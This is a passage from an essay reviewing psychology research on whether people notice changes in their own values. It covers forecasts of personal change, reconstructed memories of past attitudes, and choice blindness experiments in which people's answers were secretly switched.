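Molouki and colleagues argue that people underestimate change mainly because they neglect the possibility of getting worse. They counted a higher rating on a trait or value as an improvement because a separate group of 100 people had said they would be pleased by increases in all five traits and every value except conformity.

In the first group, personality ratings fell overall for 78 students and rose for 77. Those whose ratings fell had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points on the 0 to 100 scale, but their ratings dropped by 12.3, an error of 15.9 points. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 points and rose by 13.1, an error of 5.3. On all six measures, errors were larger among students who declined than among those who improved, but memory showed no consistent difference of this kind.

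This difference in errors seems to add less than it first appears to. The students predicted an average rise of about 5.7 points. If every student had predicted that rise, those who declined would have been wrong by about 18 points and those who improved by about 7. General optimism, combined with large rises and falls that balance out, produces unequal errors whether those changes are real or random. The evidence for the optimism is better, because random errors mostly cancel when positive and negative errors are averaged together.

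Values pose a further difficulty because a student who expects to rate all ten values half a point higher next year counts as expecting to improve, even though centring the scores would remove nearly all of this directional change. The result may mean only that young people expect to care more about almost everything, as British undergraduates did in the study by Foad, Maio and Hanel. On the absolute measure, both groups underestimated their value change, both when predicting it and when recalling it, but the objection that this reflects noise remains unanswered.

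### American and Japanese adults

The gap between recalled and predicted change also varies between countries. Haas and Omura (2021), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, compared 3,987 American participants in the second wave of MIDUS with 1,027 participants in a matching Japanese survey. Both groups rated their lives now, ten years earlier and ten years ahead. Absolute recalled change exceeded absolute predicted change by 0.34 points among the Americans and 0.16 among the Japanese.

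In a second study, 815 Americans and 794 Japanese people described their personalities at the same three points, and the gaps were 0.16 for the Americans and 0.05 for the Japanese. The national differences were statistically reliable but accounted for less than 1% of the variation between people. In the first study, the gaps were also larger among Americans for family relationships and work, but there was no reliable difference for finances or health.

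The two groups differed more clearly in the direction of change they perceived. On average across five areas of life, the Americans rated the past 0.54 points below the present and the future 0.20 above it. The Japanese participants rated the past 0.25 above the present and the future 0.34 below it. The Japanese participants expected more improvement in their personalities than the Americans did, so general pessimism can't fully explain the difference.

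Haas and Omura suggest that Americans have a stronger wish to feel that they have grown than Japanese people do. Consistent with this, Americans with higher self-esteem showed a larger gap for life satisfaction, while the Japanese survey showed no such link. But a survey taken at one time can't establish that self-esteem causes the gap.

Neither study checked people's memories against earlier ratings or their predictions against later ones. Young (2021), in *We think we’ve changed more in the past than we will change*, notes this limitation and adds that a proper follow-up would take decades. But the data already existed for the American half of the life satisfaction study, which used the same survey as Harris and Busseri. They found that people recalled their earlier satisfaction as nearly half a point lower than they had rated it at the time. So at least part of what looks like an American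 failure to imagine the future may come from remembering the past as worse than it was. Guo and Spina's results fit this explanation, since their British students also recalled more change than their Chinese students did.

### What is missing for values

Life satisfaction may be a poor guide to values, since people might expect their satisfaction to change with circumstances but see their values as part of who they are. Harris and Busseri raised this possibility, and more recent evidence supports it for personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, 887 Americans rated how much various characteristics change in people generally between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought life satisfaction changed more than most characteristics, and that the five main personality traits changed less. They tended to overestimate change in self-related characteristics such as life satisfaction,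 and to underestimate change in personality traits, compared with results from eight long-running surveys. The researchers did not ask about Schwartz's values or about what people expected for themselves.

No known study since 2022 has compared people's predictions of their own values with measurements of those values years later. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) tests people's forecasts of how their own enduring traits would change in response to one election, rather than over a decade of ordinary life.

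The direct evidence on predicted and actual values therefore comes from at most 358 young Americans, followed for a year or less. In the Dutch panel that Leijen, van Herk and Bardi analysed, most of the apparent change over one year looked like noise. Over so short a period, it is hard to tell a student who failed to foresee a change in her values from one who merely answered a little differently the second time.

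## Do people remember what they used to value?

Experimenters can avoid some of this noise by changing people's views. If they shift a whole group's views in the same direction, random errors mostly cancel in the group's average. A comparison group shows how well people remember views that nobody has tried to change. Most of this work concerns attitudes, which are views for or against something particular, such as a policy or a party. Attitudes can change in an afternoon, so these studies don't have to run for ten years.

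### Attitudes that experimenters changed

In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell published an experiment in which they asked undergraduates how much control students should have over the university curriculum. About a week later, they had the students write an essay against student control. Some of the students believed they were free to refuse, which usually makes people's opinions move toward what they have written. Afterwards, some students gave their current opinion and others tried to recall the one they had given a week earlier. Among those who believed they had a choice, the recalled opinions resembled the new opinions rather than the original ones, so these students seemed unaware that their opinions had changed.

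The blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes an experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973. They asked high school students for their opinions on social issues, including busing, the policy of taking children to schools outside their neighbourhood to integrate the races. A week or two later, students who shared the same view of busing met to discuss it. Each group also included someone secretly working for the experimenters, who came with good arguments for the other side. Opponents of busing became much less opposed, and most supporters turned against it.

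The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that their recall would be checked against the record. Former opponents of busing recalled having been far more favourable to it than they had been, and former supporters recalled, on average, having opposed it. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers accurately, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the errors. Some students may have been embarrassed to admit that they had been persuaded, but the warning about the check makes this less likely.

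It is unclear how far these results extend to values. People remember little about an answer they ticked on a form two weeks ago, and have little else to remind them of it. Marta's love of excitement at 28 left traces in her jobs, her savings and her friends' stories, and she might use any of these to correct her memory.

### What voters said they used to be

Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly can test memory over longer periods, without anyone having tried to change their minds. American election surveys have long asked people whether they think of themselves as Democrats, Republicans or independents, which political scientists usually treat as a lasting loyalty. The surveys also ask whether people ever thought of themselves differently, and if so when. Niemi, Katz and Newman (1979), in *Reconstructing Past Partisanship*, compared the answers to these questions with what the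 same people had said at the time:

| Panel | Changed, by their own answers at the time | Later reported a change | Changers who reported none | Non-changers who reported none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sample, 1972–76 | 25.8% | 5.1% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| National sample, 1956–60 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Parents of school-leavers, 1965–73 | 23.4% | 5.4% | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| School-leavers, 1965–73 | 42.2% | 25.2% | 67.4% | 83.7% |

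Adults who had changed were almost as likely to report no change as adults who hadn't. In the 1972–76 panel, about 1,200 people reported no change, and 76% of them had given the same answer in both years, compared with 75% of the whole sample.

Some of the measured change was probably noise, or too slight to be worth remembering. Of the 329 people in that panel who changed, 191 had only moved between belonging to a party and being an independent who felt closer to it. The same person might give either answer depending on the week. The 36 switches from one main party to the other are harder to dismiss. About nine in ten of these switchers reported no change at all, not even a period as an independent. In the other two adult panels, 9% and 21% of such switchers reported the switch correctly.

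People also gave inconsistent accounts of their past. The 1972–76 panel answered the questions about the past three times, and a quarter of the sample contradicted themselves about whether they had ever changed loyalties. Of those who said in 1972 that they had, 91% gave a conflicting account two or four years later, for instance by naming a different year or a different former loyalty. People who followed public affairs most of the time were only a little more accurate. At least 14% of them misreported their earlier loyalty, compared with at least 19% of the whole sample.

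The school-leavers, who were about 18 at the first interview and 26 at the second, are an exception to the general pattern. They changed more than the adults and reported more change, but 16% of those who had not changed said that they had, compared with about 4% in the adult panels. So they were more willing to report a change whether or not there had been one. At least 29% of them were wrong about their earlier loyalty, the highest figure of the four panels.

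People's memories were no more accurate over two months. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001), in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*, interviewed 163 Pennsylvania voters in August and October of the 1996 presidential campaign. The voters rated the importance of the environment, their support for welfare reform, and the candidates Bill Clinton and Bob Dole on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the topic, between 47% and 55% changed their rating by at least 10 points, but between 73% and 87% later said they had not changed.

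The voters who recalled a change were no more likely to have changed than the rest. For Dole, 44% of those who said they had changed had actually done so, as had 49% of those who said they hadn't. Voters predicted change slightly better than they remembered it. Those who said in August that their rating of the environment would probably change were somewhat more likely to change it, perhaps because they knew their opinion was unsettled.

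Lowenthal and Loewenstein acknowledge that measurement error might explain some or all of the result. A rough calculation suggests that it explains part. If each rating contained a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 10 points, half the answers would shift by 10 points or more even if no one's views had changed. But fewer than one answer in a thousand would shift by 50 points or more, and 7% actually did. Unless many voters misunderstood the scale, some had changed their minds considerably without realizing it.

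### Working backward from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation for why people miss real changes in their attitudes and also remember changes that never happened. As Lowenthal and Loewenstein summarise it, people usually reconstruct an old attitude instead of retrieving it. They start with what they think now, because that is easy to know. They then adjust it using a theory, seldom put into words, of how much this kind of attitude changes over time and what makes it change. They experience the result as a memory.

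If people relied on nothing else, the change they perceived would simply be the change they assumed. In practice they may also remember something. Let *w* be the weight that real memory carries, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect recall). For someone who judges her present values correctly,

recalled past = *w* × true past + (1 − *w*) × (present − assumed change)

and subtracting this from the present gives

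perceived change = *w* × actual change + (1 − *w*) × assumed change

Perceived change therefore falls between the actual change and the assumed one. Suppose real memory has a weight of one quarter in Marta's recall of her past values, and she has different theories about two of them. She believes she has always been careful, and that having a child made her kinder.

| | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
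| True rating at 28 | 4 | 5 |
| True rating at 38 | 6 | 5 |
| Change she assumes | 0 | +2 |
| Rating she recalls for age 28 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Change she perceives | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual change | 2 | 0 |

She assumes that how much she values security has stayed the same, so she misses most of a real change in it. She also assumes that she has grown more benevolent, so she perceives a change that didn't happen. The process is the same in both columns, and her memory is equally poor. She would underestimate change only where she assumes less of it than really happened.

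The formula also implies that when memory carries little weight, people who changed and people who didn't will give similar answers about their past. The adult panels and the Pennsylvania voters fit this prediction. The school-leavers' results would make sense if people in their mid-twenties assume they have changed since school, because they would then report more real changes and more imaginary ones.

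Gregory Markus's 1986 study of American parents and their children gives more direct support. He had a record of their political opinions from 1973, on matters such as welfare spending and equality for women, and in 1982 he asked them for their current opinions and what they remembered of their earlier ones. According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein, opinions were fairly stable over the nine years, but less stable than people thought. The parents perceived more change in their own opinions than the children did in theirs, though the two generations did not differ significantly in how much they actually changed.

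Many people believe that everyone grows more conservative with age, which seems to be false. Someone who believes this at 60 will tend to remember having been more progressive than she was, which would explain why the parents reported more change. But people more commonly assume that political opinions stay much the same over a few years unless they have an obvious reason to change.

Another reason a strong feeling can be hard to reconstruct is that calm people have difficulty imagining themselves worked up, and vice versa, as Loewenstein's earlier work found. Someone who no longer cares about an issue may therefore underestimate how much she once cared, even if she remembers which side she was on. This could matter for values, because people answering questionnaires rate how important each value is to them, not whether they are for or against it.

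### Changes that never happened

Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested the theory of growth in 1984 with a study skills course. Students rated their skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to take the course or join a waiting list for a later one. Afterward, both groups tried to recall their first ratings. Those who took the course remembered their skills as worse than they had originally said, while those on the waiting list showed no consistent error. The course did not raise grades. Its students had expected it to help, and since their skills were no better than before, they could see an improvement only by remembering their earlier skills as worse. Six months later, the students who took the course also remembered their grades from that term as better than they had been.

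The random assignment makes this evidence hard to dismiss. Both groups answered the same questions after the same interval, so noise or forgetting would not bias only the course students' errors toward improvement. To exaggerate their past weakness, those students only had to believe that a course in study skills improves study skills, which required little thought about themselves in general.

Anne Wilson and Michael Ross later argued that people also have a motive for inventing change. *From chump to champ* (2001) reported six studies of how people judge their past and present selves. People criticised their distant past selves more than their present ones, even in a study where the ratings they gave at the time showed no improvement. They also thought they had improved more than their acquaintances and siblings over the same period, which a general belief that people improve with age wouldn't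 by itself explain. Wilson and Ross proposed that people criticise a distant past self because it is an easy way to feel good about the present one.

At least one attempt to repeat the main finding failed. In *Change Over Time*, a paper from Gustavus Adolphus College, people rated themselves, an acquaintance and someone close to them, both as they were now and as they had been three and a half months earlier. They rated everyone, including themselves, about the same at both times. The short interval may matter, because Wilson and Ross expected people to criticise only past selves that feel distant. However, the study also tried to vary how distant the earlier date felt, and this made no difference.

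People may judge their younger selves unfavorably even without wanting to feel better about themselves. Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, assume that good qualities are more common than bad ones but less varied. Most people are friendly and honest in much the same way, while there are many different ways to be difficult. The qualities Marta shares with her younger self are therefore likely to be good, and any differences are more likely to involve faults. If she is asked how she has changed, she looks for differences, and so she judges her younger self unfavorably.

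Outside the laboratory, the Americans in Harris and Busseri's survey made a similar error when they recalled an improvement in their lives that their earlier ratings did not show. The voters in the panels, however, missed changes in their own politics. Together, the studies suggest that people tend to remember what fits their assumptions about the subject. They tend to assume that their politics stay the same and that their skills and lives improve.

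It isn't clear whether people see their values as a fixed core of who they are or as something that has matured. The 2013 surveys can't settle the question because they had no records of participants' earlier values.

### Comparing perceived change with measured change and with other people's reports

*Do people know how their personality has changed?* (Richard Robins and colleagues, 2005) followed 290 students through college. The students completed a personality questionnaire when they arrived and again four years later, then rated how much they had changed on each of the five main traits. Most thought they had changed substantially, and their impressions corresponded somewhat to the measured changes. They were more accurate than the voters in Pennsylvania, but still far from exact.

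Older people describe themselves as much more stable. *Self-Perceptions of Stability and Change in Personality at Midlife* asked 2,242 middle-aged graduates of the University of North Carolina how much they had changed over the previous six years. Just over half said they had stayed the same, 38.5% said they had changed a little, and 9% said they had changed a good deal. Since personality and values both change more in early adulthood than in middle age, the students and the graduates may both have been roughly right on average.

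However, people can be right on average about how much they have changed without remembering their past. In the formula above, a person with no memory (*w* = 0) perceives the right amount of change if her theory happens to be correct. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* suggests that this happens. People's beliefs about how they change over their lives matched the findings of long-running studies for emotional stability, openness and two aspects of extraversion, but not for agreeableness or conscientiousness. Their beliefs about how people in general change agreed and disagreed with those findings on the same traits, so they may have been applying a general theory of ageing to themselves. To show that people remember their own past, a study has to find that those who changed more than their peers know they did.

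Friends and relatives offer another check, because they don't share a person's wish to look good or her access to her own present feelings. If they rate her at both dates, their ratings show whether other people noticed a change that appears in her questionnaire scores. Their memories are weaker evidence if they only look back from the later date. A husband who believes that motherhood makes women kinder may imagine the same past change as his wife, and their agreement would then prove very little.

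Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2020), in *Personality change*, used both methods with 1,630 older adults, with an average age of about 62. The participants and people who knew them well rated the participants' personalities three times, about six and a half years apart. In the last round, both groups also said how they thought the participants had changed. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, a later study of college students, describes the agreement between the participants' repeated ratings and those of the people who knew them as strong for all five traits. This is good evidence that the changes older people record on questionnaires are not just noise, which the studies of voters could not establish.

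Oltmanns and colleagues concluded that their results support the validity of both the repeated ratings and the retrospective reports, and that informants see things that people miss about themselves. So people in their sixties seem to have some knowledge of how they have changed, and *w* is not zero. Studies of this kind are rare, and *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* calls their results inconsistent. The other studies followed new roommates for 15 weeks, newlyweds for two years and romantic partners for a year and a half, which may be too short for much change to occur or for anyone to notice it.

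Informants would probably help less with values than with traits. A friend can see that Marta talks less at parties than she used to, but has to guess whether she turned down a job abroad because she wanted security or because her child had just started school.

None of the studies of politics, skills or personality described here measured Schwartz's ten values. Molouki and colleagues tested how well people recall them, but over a year at most and without allowing for noise. The Dutch panel that Leijen, van Herk and Bardi analysed would allow a much better test, because it has the same people's ratings over 12 years. Researchers could ask its members to recall how they rated each value in the first few rounds, and compare their answers with the average of those rounds, which would be less noisy than any single round. They could also ask members beforehand how much they think people's values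 change with age, to see whether their errors lean toward what they assume.

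## Do people notice when a stated choice or moral view is switched?

Participants in the memory experiments had a week or more to forget their earlier answers. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers at Lund University in Sweden shortened that gap to seconds or minutes. They secretly replaced people's answers and asked them to explain the new ones. People missed about half of the replacements in some experiments and most of them in others. In some cases, people's opinions later moved toward the replacement answers.

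### The card trick

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method with 120 people and 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. In each round, the experimenter held up a pair, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, in six of the rounds, explained the choice.

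In three of those six rounds, the experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. A couple of seconds after pointing to one woman, the participant was looking at the other and explaining why she was more attractive.

Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, so the researchers excluded them. The other 118 faced 354 switches in total and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Afterward the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the switched pictures. Even counting these later claims, people detected at most 26% of the switches.

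Some participants could look at each pair for two seconds, some for five, and some for as long as they liked. Unlimited time helped a little, but even then, with the less similar faces, people noticed no more than 27% of the switches on the spot. Overall, they did no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those just as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. One man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. That reason can't have produced his choice, so it was a post-hoc rationalization, a reason supplied only afterwards, which the Lund researchers call confabulation. But other explanations fitted only the original face. One person, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen her for her smile. So people sometimes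 kept their original reasons even when they missed the switch.

The researchers also described the experiment, as if it were hypothetical, to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have spotted such a switch.

### Moral statements and election issues

Most people care little about which of two strangers' faces they prefer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran the same test on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The rest rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

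Some of the survey's statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning, so that "forbidden" had become "permitted". Their ratings stayed the same, so someone who had rated the original statement at 8 now appeared to hold the view that a 2 would have expressed. The experimenter asked participants to turn back and read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and checked each time that they understood what their rating implied ("so you do agree that...?").

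Participants corrected about 41% of the reversals on the spot. Including the reversals that they only later said had felt wrong, they caught about 47%. Three raters who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts and judged what each person had argued for. They found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their original view in at least one reversed case. People were no worse at catching reversals on general principles than on current issues, though the politically active were better at catching reversed issues.

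In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. The voters marked their views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as petrol tax. The experimenter watched and secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the first. The false sheet changed about seven answers per person, by an average of 36 points on a 100-point scale. The 113 voters who received a false sheet discussed about four of the changed answers each and corrected 22% of those. Only one voter suspected tampering. The others who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of the voters accepted a total that put them in the opposite political camp.

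Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet instead of paper and glue. They recruited 150 people on the Lund campus for one experiment and 264 for a second, and analysed the answers of 140 and 232 of them, respectively. Participants rated 12 policy statements from 0 to 100, then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the other side of the midpoint. Participants could use an on-screen button to change any answer they thought was wrong.

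Reports of these experiments sometimes confuse the share of switches that people missed with the share of people who missed at least one. In the moral survey, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, but participants overall missed about 53% of the reversals. If someone has a 53% chance of missing each of two reversals, independently, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.47², or 78%, and the chance of missing both is 0.53², or 28%.

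| Survey | People with switched answers in the analysis | Switched answers each person discussed | Switches caught | Result per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral statements | 160 | 2 | 47% | 69% missed at least one |
| Election issues | 113 | 4 on average | 22% | 47% caught none |
| Policies, first experiment | 140 | 2 | 48% | 72% missed at least one, 32% caught none |
| Policies, second experiment | 232 | 2 | 50% | 70% missed at least one, 29% caught none |

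### After people accept a false answer

Missing a switch can alter what people choose next. Strandberg and colleagues report that in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), participants who had received the wrong face were more likely than before to choose the one they had originally rejected when they later chose between the same faces again. They also report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a change in preferences for faces shortly after a switch, but no trace of it a week later.

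The Swedish voters also rated their voting intention before and after the survey, on a 100-point scale from certain support for the left to certain support for the right. On average, their intention shifted 16 points toward the false total. In a control group of 47 voters with unaltered sheets, it shifted 2 points toward the true total. Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of the voters were open to changing sides, but this includes 18% who were undecided at the start. About 29% gave up a definite position; a third of them switched sides and the rest became undecided.

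Results from other countries differ. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports no change in voting intentions in Argentina. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false answers made Americans see themselves as more open to the competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

Strandberg and colleagues measured how long such effects last. Participants rated the same policies again on paper a few minutes after the switch, and once more about a week later. Half, chosen at random, had explained each answer to the experimenter, while the rest had only read it out and confirmed it. In combined estimates from the two experiments, people who accepted and explained a false answer had moved about 30 points toward it within minutes and were still about 20 points closer a week later. Those who had only confirmed it moved about 20 points, and 10 of those points remained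 after a week. When people had corrected the answer, their opinions hardly moved.

These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat. People tended to accept switches on opinions they were less confident about, and those opinions might have moved more easily anyway. Comparing all the switched answers, corrected or not, with the untouched ones is safer because the tablet switched answers at random. By this comparison, the switches moved opinions by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second within minutes, and by 5 and 7 points after a week. If the corrected switches had no effect, the whole shift came from the half that people accepted. Each accepted switch would then have moved an opinion by roughly 9 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second after a week, still a substantial change from one conversation.

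Noise is a much smaller problem here than in the studies of predicted change, because Strandberg and colleagues averaged signed changes. In the first experiment, opinions on the untouched statements moved by only about two points on average over the week. Of the individual answers to those statements, 12% crossed the midpoint of the scale, compared with 41% where people had accepted a false answer. In the second experiment, these figures were 17% and 47%.

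The added effect of explaining an answer is less certain. It appears when only accepted answers are compared, but people who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of them, so the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable. Across all the switched answers, explaining made a difference of only about three points, which was not reliably different from zero in either experiment. In the second experiment, people who talked for longer about a false answer they accepted did not shift more than people who talked briefly.

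### A change with nothing to remember it by

The students who argued about busing or wrote essays against their own views also failed to notice that their opinions had changed. But they could remember the discussion or the essay, and might have wondered whether it had influenced them. Nobody argued with Strandberg's participants or gave them new information, and as far as they knew, they had only gone over their own answers. The researchers had a rating from before the switch, two from after it, and untouched answers for comparison. This makes the result some of the best evidence that people can fail to notice a measured change in their own attitudes.

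Suppose a participant rates a policy at 75, is later shown a false rating of 25 and accepts it as her own, and a week later rates the policy at 55. Her actual change is −20. If she now believes her first answer was 25, she perceives a change of +30 and thinks she has become more favorable to the policy, when she has become less so. If she has forgotten the number and assumes she always thought as she does now, she perceives no change. In both cases she is mistaken only about her past opinion.

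Strandberg and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they felt their views had changed, though the question would have been easy to add to the final session. We can therefore only infer that participants didn't notice the change. The inference is reasonable, because participants had accepted the false answers as their own and learned of the trick only after the last rating. Earlier work by the same laboratory also found that accepting a false choice distorts people's later memory of what they chose.

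The researchers don't regard the shift as irrational. A participant has a faint memory of her answer and a written record that contradicts it. If she trusts both equally as evidence of her opinion, she should end up about halfway between them. In the first experiment, the average answer was about 23 points from the midpoint, and the tablet moved answers to an average of 25 points on the other side, a change of about 48 points. Half of that is 24 points, close to the shifts of 20 and 30 that people showed within minutes of accepting a false answer.

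### Can people undo the effect?

Correcting a false answer on the spot seems to prevent most of the change in opinion, although people who make corrections also tend to hold firmer opinions. Some of the change may happen before the correction. In the second experiment, the longer people spent on a false answer before correcting it, the further their opinion later moved toward it. The researchers think, from informal observation, that some participants began to justify the false answer before they realised it was wrong.

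There is less evidence about how learning of the trick afterward affects people's opinions. In the moral and election surveys, researchers revealed the trick at the end of the session and didn't test opinions again. Strandberg and colleagues revealed it only after the final rating. In the face experiment that found no effect after a week, participants had apparently learned of the switches before they chose again. That may be why the effect disappeared, but faces may also leave weaker impressions than political arguments do. Researchers could test whether this knowledge matters by revealing the trick to a random half of the participants after the first session and comparing the two groups' opinions a week later.

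### Politeness, weak opinions and silent detection

Participants may notice a switch but say nothing because it is awkward to tell an experimenter he handed them the wrong card. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the 2005 experiment ruled this out. In the surveys, corrections were also less embarrassing because participants could say they had misread the question, and the tablet had a button for making corrections.

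Politeness may still play a part, since *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic with food and drink, notes that the face trick works better with an experimenter than on a screen. But the effect does not disappear on a screen. Before the card experiment, Johansson and colleagues ran three small computer versions, in which people detected 19% of switches between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's. In the version with women's faces, 9 of the 22 participants caught none of their five switches.

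Politeness is also a poor explanation for the later shifts. Someone who had only pretended to agree with a false answer might keep pretending on a form a few minutes later, but would have little reason to do so after a week.

Another objection, which has a good deal of truth in it, is that people miss switches only when they don't care about the answer. In Strandberg's second experiment, people's average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 58 for those they didn't. In the moral survey, people also caught more reversals of extreme ratings. But reversing an extreme rating changes it more, from 9 to 1 rather than from 6 to 4, so the size of the change may explain part of the difference.

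But people with strong opinions still missed some switches. When participants in the moral survey had chosen a rating at either end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions caught no more reversals than anyone else, and Swedish voters who rated themselves as more politically engaged were no better at noticing switches. In Strandberg's second experiment, scores on three short puzzles that test whether people reconsider their first answer predicted who would catch a switch.

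Raising the stakes also doesn't seem to help people notice a switch much, at least for tastes. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) let supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before a second taste or sniff. The pairs included some as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. *The Psychologist* reports that trying to increase shoppers' motivation did not change how often they noticed.

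Some people may register a switch without reporting it. In two later experiments, researchers measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise or mental effort. The pupils widened after a switch whether or not the participant reported it, and the researchers concluded that people had detected mismatches they failed to mention. The Argentine experiment also supports this, because people were less confident about switched answers even when they had not detected the switch. However, in the 2005 face experiment and the study of jam and tea, researchers found no such loss of confidence in people's explanations.

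A wider pupil can't show whether someone noticed the switch and kept quiet, vaguely sensed that something was off, or noticed nothing. If many participants noticed and kept quiet, the published detection rates are too low. If they had only a vague sense or none, the rates fairly measure what people can report. A pupil reaction alone wouldn't enable Marta to tell a friend that her own values have changed.

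### A false record and a real change

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers falsify the record of an answer in a moment and leave the underlying opinion alone, at least at first. Value drift changes the values themselves over years, usually without anyone tampering with the record. Strandberg's participants who changed their opinions did so after forming a false belief about the past, whereas Marta's values changed before she misremembered having always been careful.

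The experiments also made noticing harder in one way, because a written record in one's own hand is strong evidence and few people have reason to suspect a forgery. Marta's old letters and photographs are genuine, so she could learn the truth by looking at them. But the experiments made noticing easier in another way, because they reversed opinions outright and had participants look straight at the result. Marta's priorities drift gradually, and no one puts her earlier and present ones side by side and asks her to account for them.

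The experiments are evidence that people don't reliably check an answer attributed to them against what they thought moments earlier, and that accepting a false one can change what they think. The detection rates of 13% and 50% don't measure how often people notice that their values have changed. If Marta misremembers herself as always having been careful, the same process might strengthen her present caution, but no one has tested the effect of such false memories over years.

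The general principles in the moral survey come closest to values, but in 2018 Strandberg and colleagues described the effect of false answers about personal values as an open question. Wu's 2026 study extended the method to annotators and language models. Nobody appears to have switched people's ratings of Schwartz's ten values and measured the same values again months later. Such a study would show whether a false answer can change how important people consider something as broad as security.

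## Why do people explain their present values instead of detecting a change?

People who missed a switch in the choice-blindness experiments often gave reasons for an answer they had never chosen. Similar explanations could hide a real change of values even when no one has tampered with the record. Suppose Marta has come to care more about security without noticing the change or its causes. When a friend asks why she turned down the posting abroad, she looks for a reason that seems plausible now and says, "I've always been careful." Her answer explains the decision but places the start of her caution much too early.

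Experiments give fairly good evidence that people often fail to notice what influenced them and offer plausible reasons instead. There is much less evidence that these reasons make a new value seem like one they have long held.

### Stockings and detergent

The best-known experiments on influences people fail to notice come from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that this was because people were used to looking through the goods before settling on something. No shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

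They also acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, adds that people who fail to report a reason may still have access to it. The question had no right answer, so it may have been sensible to pick any pair and defend the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal.

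Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments avoids the problem of identical goods. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then asked them to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

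Some of these reasons may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected word without the pair, they made up about half of those who gave it. But even when the researchers asked directly about the pairs, students' answers didn't match the pairs' influence. For some words, no students reported any influence, and for others, the number who reported it was more than twice the number the pair had probably affected.

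### When an outsider could explain the choice as well

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people don't observe the causes of their judgments but explain them using general theories about what causes what, most of which they share with the people around them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving participants a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and compared groups to calculate how each detail affected judgments of her. Participants estimated how each detail had affected their own judgments, and outsiders who had not read the file guessed how such details would affect theirs.

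The table shows how closely the average answers agreed, with 1 meaning a perfect correlation:

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

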